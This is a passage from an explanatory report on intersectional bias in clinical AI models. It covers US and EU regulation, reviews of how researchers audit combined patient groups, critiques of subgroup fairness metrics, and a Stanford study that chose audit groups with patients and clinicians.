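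A more serious gap is that the duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, not its results. Most risk formulas use age or sex, so the duty covers them. But the chest X-ray networks described earlier showed bias even though they received only images. A hospital would probably have no specific duty to identify such a network as a risk, although the general ban would still apply.

The list of attributes also leaves out income and insurance, so the regulation protects the young Medicaid patients in the X-ray audit only on the basis of age.

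The regulation applies to hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money, and generally not to the companies that sell them models. It does not define "reasonable efforts" by an error rate, a statistical test or a minimum number of patients. A small hospital may therefore have to judge a purchased model without access to the training data and with only a few of its own patients in each combined group.

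### Weaker federal enforcement

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation to the extent that they treat gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the government will not enforce those parts and that the rest remains in force. The court did not strike down Section 92.210. If a model gives worse advice about Black transgender women, federal officials can still consider the women's race and sex, but cannot use this regulation against discrimination based on gender identity.

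In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made a broader change by ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the civil rights law that bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Its earlier rules had prohibited practices that were discriminatory in effect as well as in purpose, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains. HHS issued the new rule without asking for public comment, and it took effect immediately.

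The change to the Title VI regulations matters for clinical models because developers rarely intend them to fail a particular group. Section 1557 relies partly on those regulations, so complaints based only on a model's unequal results for different races are now probably weaker. HHS did not say in its announcement how the change affects section 92.210. The change does not cover sex, age or disability, so it is unclear what a complainant would have to prove about a model that harms older Black women in particular.

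HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. But this helps small groups least, because their statistics are the weakest evidence, as in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*.

Supporters of the change argue that the old rules encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to avoid investigation. The head of the department's civil rights office said it would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". An intersectional audit sorts patients by race to measure errors, not to decide who gets care. The announcement does not prohibit such audits, but some hospitals may now be more reluctant to run them.

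### What US software makers must disclose

The US government also certifies electronic health record software. A rule issued in 2024 required makers of certified software to let hospitals see 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supplied. These included how the developer had tried to make the model fair and any measurements of its fairness. The rule did not specify a fairness measure or require results for combined groups, so comparing men with women could be enough.

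In December 2025, the government proposed removing these disclosure requirements in HTI-5, the rule on certified software mentioned earlier. Hospitals therefore can't count on receiving this information, but they can ask for it in their contracts. A contract can also be more specific than the 2024 rule, for example by requiring the number of cases behind each error rate.

### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

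The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on developers. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Developers of a high-risk system must use data that sufficiently represent the people hospitals will use it on. They must also identify gaps in the data, look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce those biases.

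These duties refer to "groups of persons" but do not specify whether this includes groups defined by more than one characteristic. A regulator could reasonably decide that a model for all adults needs enough data on older women from ethnic minorities, but the Act sets no minimum amount.

To look for bias, a developer may need data that European privacy law restricts, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. They must also limit access to the data, keep it secure, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

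The permission is especially useful for small combined groups, whose members are hard to anonymize. But the duty to delete is a drawback for the same groups, because a developer who deletes patients' ethnicity after each correction cannot pool old cases with new ones.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organizations that use AI, including hospitals, and to systems that are not high-risk. This would help because a hospital can often see better than a developer how a model performs on the hospital's patients. The Commission also proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, for which the original start date was August 2027.

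### Five deaths in intensive care

The intensive-care model described earlier predicted only two of five deaths among Black women who had neither Medicare nor Medicaid. The table shows what each law or standard would require if it applied to that model.

| Law or standard | Who would have to act | What they would have to do about this group |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Developers who choose to follow it | If they selected the group, report the result and its uncertainty, and plan how to manage the risk |
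| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers who publish the model and follow the checklist | Report the result if they consider this a key subgroup |
| SGBA Plus | Canadian federal health bodies | Consider how race, sex and income act together, with no set test |
| Section 1557 | US hospitals with federal funding | Make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination if the model uses race, sex or age |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers, once the duties apply | Look for bias and for gaps in the data |

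None of them clearly requires anyone to collect more cases. The EU Act comes closest, because it also requires developers to work out how to address any data gap that prevents compliance.

### How often do researchers check combinations?

*Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, a review of 22 publications, found that seven (32%) considered two or more kinds of disadvantage. The other 15 looked at single categories or only described the patients' demographics.

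The standard for counting the seven was low. Most often they combined age with factors such as digital skills, language or health. Work on public health surveillance mainly discussed such combinations as an ethical concern, without analysing data. One study went further and examined how race, neighbourhood disadvantage and not sharing a language with staff jointly affected AI-supported decisions in neurological intensive care.

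The review covered bias, patient empowerment and access to digital care, so 32% is not an estimate for clinical prediction models. The share for those models is probably lower, because many researchers who develop them are not studying inequality.

Even fairness specialists often examine only one attribute at a time, as in the studies described earlier on statin eligibility, data from other hospitals and net benefit.

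Many studies also leave out more basic information. Collins and colleagues cite a long series of reviews showing that papers on prediction models often omit key details. Alderman and colleagues cite similar findings about health datasets, whose documentation often does not show who is in them. These reviews came before the new standards, so they cannot show whether the standards have improved reporting.

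In a 2025 review cited by Dinh and colleagues, Amaya-Santos and others examined guidance documents on AI in health care. They found large gaps and inconsistencies in how the documents deal with intersectional bias, particularly for disability and citizenship.

Dinh and colleagues are reviewing studies that apply intersectionality to medical AI. They intend to separate studies that only mention intersectionality as background from those that use it in their methods, in work with patients or in how hospitals put AI into practice. Their search in January 2026 found 4,191 records, and they planned to submit the results for publication by the end of October. No results have appeared yet.

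The review probably misses much of the technical research, because computer scientists publish much of their fairness research at conferences. The team searched medical, nursing and psychology databases and excluded conference material from two of them. The review also covers only studies that apply intersectionality, so it cannot show what share of all clinical models has been tested on combined groups.

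## Is checking more subgroups enough to count as intersectionality?

Checking more subgroups is only part of an intersectional analysis. It can show that a model misses more disease in Black women, but not why, or whether a hospital should use the model. Critics argue that computer scientists have reduced a theory about power to a list of groups. Much of this criticism is sound, although some of it applies less well to medicine than to hiring or policing. The studies below contain little evidence on whether the critics' alternatives work better.

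### Which groups should an auditor check?

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Kong (2022) criticizes the usual standard, under which an algorithm is fair if some statistic is about equal across all combinations of protected attributes. She objects that this directs attention to being Black and being a woman, when the problem is racism and sexism.

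Kong's main example is an audit of three companies' face analysis systems, which had error rates between 20.8% and 34.7% for Black women, but no higher than 7.1% for white women and 12.0% for Black men. This is clearer evidence of an interaction than most medical audits provide, because even the highest rates for white women and Black men add up to only 19.1%. An engineer might conclude that the training data contained too few pictures of Black women and add more, whereas Kong asks why there were so few. She suggests that the people who collected the images had absorbed a habit of treating white men as typical humans, and that mostly white and male teams of developers did not notice the result. She does not test these explanations, but they address causes that error rates alone don't show.

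Kong also argues that the usual standard provides no way to choose which groups to check. Thirty binary attributes produce more than a billion combined groups, about three for every person in the United States, so an auditor has to leave most of them out. Some computer scientists keep only the groups with enough data. Kong calls this another form of gerrymandering, because a group may be rare in the data due to the oppression it faces.

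In her hypothetical example, a hiring algorithm favours Asian men who hold work visas and studied on the US East Coast over Asian men who are citizens and studied on the West Coast. Statistics can show the difference, but not whether it is a coincidence or an injustice that calls for protection. Sometimes the system has no category for the relevant group. Airport body scanners that require staff to select "male" or "female" can raise false alarms about nonbinary travellers, but nobody can use the scanners' categories to compare that group's false-alarm rate with others.

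Kong is right that no calculation can settle which groups matter. The choice requires political judgement, but it need not be arbitrary. A hospital can publish its reasons for checking a group, such as a history of worse care or biological grounds for expecting different test results, and patients can challenge those reasons.

### Equal error rates in an unjust practice

*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on intersectionality and AI fairness for six themes from the work of the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge. Nearly all (97%) dealt with complexity, which in practice often meant combining attributes, but only 57% dealt with social context and 53% with power.

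The standard was generous, because a paper needed to address only one of three or four questions on a theme. For relationality, which concerns the connections between systems of power, the share of papers that met it fell from 60% to 7% when the reviewers required answers to at least three questions. These percentages are rough, because the sample was small and came from a single Google Scholar search, and only 11 of the papers had three reviewers.

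Ovalle and colleagues' most important argument is that an algorithm can treat groups equally while serving an unjust practice. Some fairness researchers test their methods on algorithms that predict which defendants will commit another crime. Ovalle and colleagues regard such predictions as a product of selective policing and punishment, so they do not accept more equal error rates as progress towards justice.

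The same problem can arise in health care. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss appointments, and stops offering convenient times to those it flags. In one group, 30% of patients miss appointments, often because they lack transport, compared with 10% in another group. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the patients who would miss an appointment and 10% of those who would attend. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but 31% of the first group lose access to convenient times, compared with 17% of the second. If the clinic used the same flags to offer free transport, the first group would get more help.

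Kong draws a similar distinction between weak fairness, which removes bias from an algorithm, and strong fairness, which uses the algorithm to make society fairer. In her example, a philosophy department has 30 white male applicants and 3 Black female applicants. Admitting a third of each group brings in 10 white men and 1 Black woman, which leaves the field about as unequal as before. Kong would therefore accept a higher admission rate for Black women.

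This argument does not apply easily to diagnosis, because flagging more healthy Black women would not help them. It is stronger when a hospital has to ration something useful, such as places in a support programme.

Ovalle and colleagues object when researchers use data on white women and Black men to estimate results for Black women without stating the social assumptions behind the method. They do not reject subgroup checks or statistics in general. MAIHDA and structured regression also borrow information across groups, so the criticism applies to any study that uses them without explaining why the groups' circumstances should be similar.

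### Who takes part?

In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) focus on what developers should do differently. They searched two AI ethics conferences for papers that mentioned intersectionality and found 268, of which 63 took the broader view that includes power and social context. They collected 206 recommendations from those 63 papers.

Vethman and colleagues start from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithmic system helped the authorities unfairly target 26,000 families for fraud. The effects were especially severe for people with dual nationality. Equal error rates do little for a parent who cannot contest a false accusation. The researchers therefore want developers to involve the people at risk from the start, pay them, agree on how much control they have, and give them a safe way to complain, if necessary as an anonymous group.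 They also want developers to begin by asking whether AI suits the problem.

Affected people may seldom have this much influence, but Vethman and colleagues did not measure how often they do. Dinh and colleagues note that this is still unknown for medical AI.

Vethman and colleagues discussed their recommendations with 27 people at a Dutch research institute who had all worked on AI projects. They acknowledge that they did not check the recommendations with affected communities. Some participants doubted that their employers would let them question a project's purpose, and said that funding sometimes requires an AI solution. Others feared making mistakes. One asked, "There can be so many intersections. How do you check all of them?"

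The broader standard is also hard to meet. Turcios and colleagues compared three machine learning projects with guidelines based on the founding texts of intersectionality and found gaps in all three, including one that had run design workshops based on intersectional feminist methods. A hospital will therefore struggle to tell when it has done enough.

### Additive thinking in 172 articles

The criticism extends beyond AI. *Intersectional approaches to data* (Bentley, Muyoya and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles from many disciplines that described their approach as intersectional. About 43% of them mainly used what Collins calls additive thinking, which combines categories that researchers had previously studied separately. This was especially common in quantitative research. Two coders agreed on how to classify 90% of the articles.

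Additive thinking is different from an additive pattern in statistics. Bentley and colleagues use the face analysis audit as an example of additive thinking because it combined race and gender, even though its error rates for Black women were far above the sum of the separate effects of race and gender. A researcher who adds interaction terms to a regression but still reports only which groups do worse is open to the same criticism. A study could also find a perfectly additive pattern and still avoid additive thinking by tracing the disadvantages to particular laws or institutions.

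Another 38% of the articles used what Collins calls articulation, which examines how categories and institutions combine in a particular place and time. Bentley and colleagues identify three habits in this work: explaining the history of an inequality, connecting individuals to the institutions around them, and considering the researcher's own position. They recommend these habits to data scientists but consider additive thinking a useful first step. Most of the articulation articles were qualitative, so they offer limited guidance to anyone building or auditing a clinical model.

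### What a table of groups can achieve

Measured gaps can lead to action, which is the best reply to the critics. A comparison of Black and white patients led researchers and the manufacturer to change what the cost-based algorithm predicted. This went beyond equalizing error rates, and the critics want more such changes.

Vethman and colleagues accept that measurement can expose injustice, but warn against using it to certify a system as free of bias. Kong calls debiasing across combined groups "a step forward". Some technical researchers also concede points. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* acknowledges that its approach is inadequate for reducing intersectional bias because it neglects small groups, but defends checking every group that has enough data. *Differential Fairness*, which develops the ratio-based definition discussed earlier, argues that its criteria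 can be met in practice and calls for closer work with the humanities and social sciences.

Some defenders of measurement also accept that an audit may show a hospital should not use a model. Himmelreich and colleagues write that fairness probably requires more than estimating a model's properties. In their pessimist's test, as in the commentary led by Elle Lett, a lack of data is a reason to hold back from using a model. This answers part of the criticism but does not help with a model that works well for everyone but serves a harmful purpose.

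### Measuring the conditions behind the categories

Researchers can also openly treat race and sex as imperfect proxies for racism and sexism. Vethman and colleagues recommend that teams discuss race as a social construct, so that they do not mistake race itself for the cause of a gap that comes from racial inequality. A proxy may be enough to detect a problem, but to explain it, researchers need to measure the underlying conditions, such as segregation or access to care.

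Suppose a model misses 15% of sick patients who have a regular doctor and 45% of those who do not, because their records contain fewer earlier test results. If 10% of white women and 50% of Black women lack a regular doctor, the model misses 18% of sick white women and 30% of sick Black women. A table by race and sex would show this gap of 12 percentage points, but explaining it requires data on access, which would show that the model works equally well for Black and white women with the same access. A hospital could then find doctors for the patients who lack one or order the missing tests, which would help them more than adjusting their scores by race.

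Explaining the gap does not make it acceptable. Even if an analyst adjusted for access and reported no racial difference, the model would still miss 30% of sick Black women.

Segregation is a property of a place, so researchers measure it differently. A common measure is the index of dissimilarity:

D = ½ × Σ |bᵢ / B − wᵢ / W|

Here bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white residents in neighbourhood i, and B and W are the totals for the city. If one of a city's two neighbourhoods contains 80% of the Black residents and 20% of the white residents, D is 0.6, so 60% of either group would have to move for both groups to be spread in the same way. Everyone in the city has the same score, so D cannot replace data on individuals. Researchers need both to find out, for example, whether segregation is associated with worse care for Black women than for Black men.

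Bentley and colleagues describe a study by Alvarez and Evans that adapts MAIHDA to places. The study groups US neighbourhoods, instead of people, by racial make-up, income, education, the share of households headed by women, and whether they are in a metropolitan area. It found that environmental health risks varied with many of these characteristics in combination, including family structure, which researchers rarely examine.

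This approach brings the analysis closer to the conditions that cause harm, but it needs a lot of data about places. Linking those data to patients can threaten their privacy. Bentley and colleagues cite research on undocumented migrants that recommends collecting as little personal information as possible.

### Choosing groups with patients and clinicians

Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, first reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI to see how researchers usually choose groups. Ninety percent of the studies used demographic groups, 19% used socioeconomic groups and 14% used clinical groups, such as patients with a particular disease. None used disability or limited English proficiency.

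They then interviewed 28 people about three AI tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. Eleven were patients, and the others were clinicians, developers and staff involved in the projects. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether any patients were more likely than others to be harmed. From the answers, they identified eleven groups of patients who might be at higher risk.

| Tool | Purpose | Groups that might be at risk |
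|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Identify laboratory tests that are unlikely to be useful | Patients taking drugs to prevent blood clots; patients with low platelet counts; patients having chemotherapy; patients on dialysis; patients grouped by length of stay; patients with conditions such as cancer or sepsis |
| HeartRead | Detect a rare thickening of the heart muscle | Young Black athletes |
| SendOff | Predict who will return to hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English; patients who are poor, uninsured or lack stable housing; patients from outside Stanford; patients with conditions such as diabetes, mental illness or frailty |

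Most of these groups are clinical or socioeconomic, and an auditor who checked only race, sex and age would have missed nearly all of them. The groups arise for specific reasons. For example, heart tracings that suggest disease in a person of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. Patients who cannot read their discharge instructions may take the wrong medicine and return to hospital, and translated instructions may help them more than a better prediction.

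The young Black athletes are the only intersectional group that includes race. One clinician could not think of any way LabAlert would be unfair to racial minorities, but people's expectations are unreliable, as the glaucoma model's poor results for white men showed. Interviews are therefore a good way to find groups to add to an audit, but the fact that interviewees don't expect a problem is not a good reason to leave a group out.

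According to the study, patients helped name only three of the eleven groups, all for SendOff. Stanford recruited them through its programme for patient and family partners, which may include few people who lack housing or speak little English. Such patients could probably say more about the risks they face than other people could.

### Has participation changed a model or an outcome?

The Stanford case studies show that interviews can change the list of groups. Mahamadou and colleagues do not report that the interviews led to changes in any of the tools, or that patients fared better as a result. They also did not measure the tools' error rates in the eleven groups, so most of the risks are still informed suspicions. The last risk in the table has the most support, because a developer said that earlier versions of SendOff had performed worse for those patients.

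Some of the groups would be hard to audit at present because hospitals do not reliably record limited English or unstable housing. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend adding standard fields for interpreter use, preferred language, housing and more detailed insurance status. Asking people can also correct false assumptions about what they are willing to disclose. Bentley and colleagues cite research on British cultural organizations, some of which were reluctant to ask staff about their sexual orientation because they expected objections. Staff who took part welcomed the question because they had experienced discrimination that nobody had recorded.

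Some evidence suggests that grouping patients by clinical features can improve a model. Mahamadou and colleagues cite work on breast cancer prediction in which correcting poor performance for patients with dense breasts also reduced disparities for Black patients. This supports consulting clinicians, but it does not show that patients' participation caused the improvement.

Outside health care, Vethman and colleagues describe a project in which researchers and activists jointly designed datasets and models for monitoring killings of women. Participation clearly shaped what they built, but without a comparison, it is harder to know whether the result was better than a tool researchers would have designed alone.

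A hospital could test fairly cheaply whether involving patients and clinicians improves an audit of a model. Before the audit, it could ask them to list the groups they expect the model to fail, and ask a statistician to make a separate list from the data. It could then compare the model's errors in both sets of groups, using only patients whose records were not used for either list. If the patients and clinicians identified serious failures that the statistician missed, the hospital would have good evidence for involving them. It would still need to follow patients after changing the model to find out whether their care improved.
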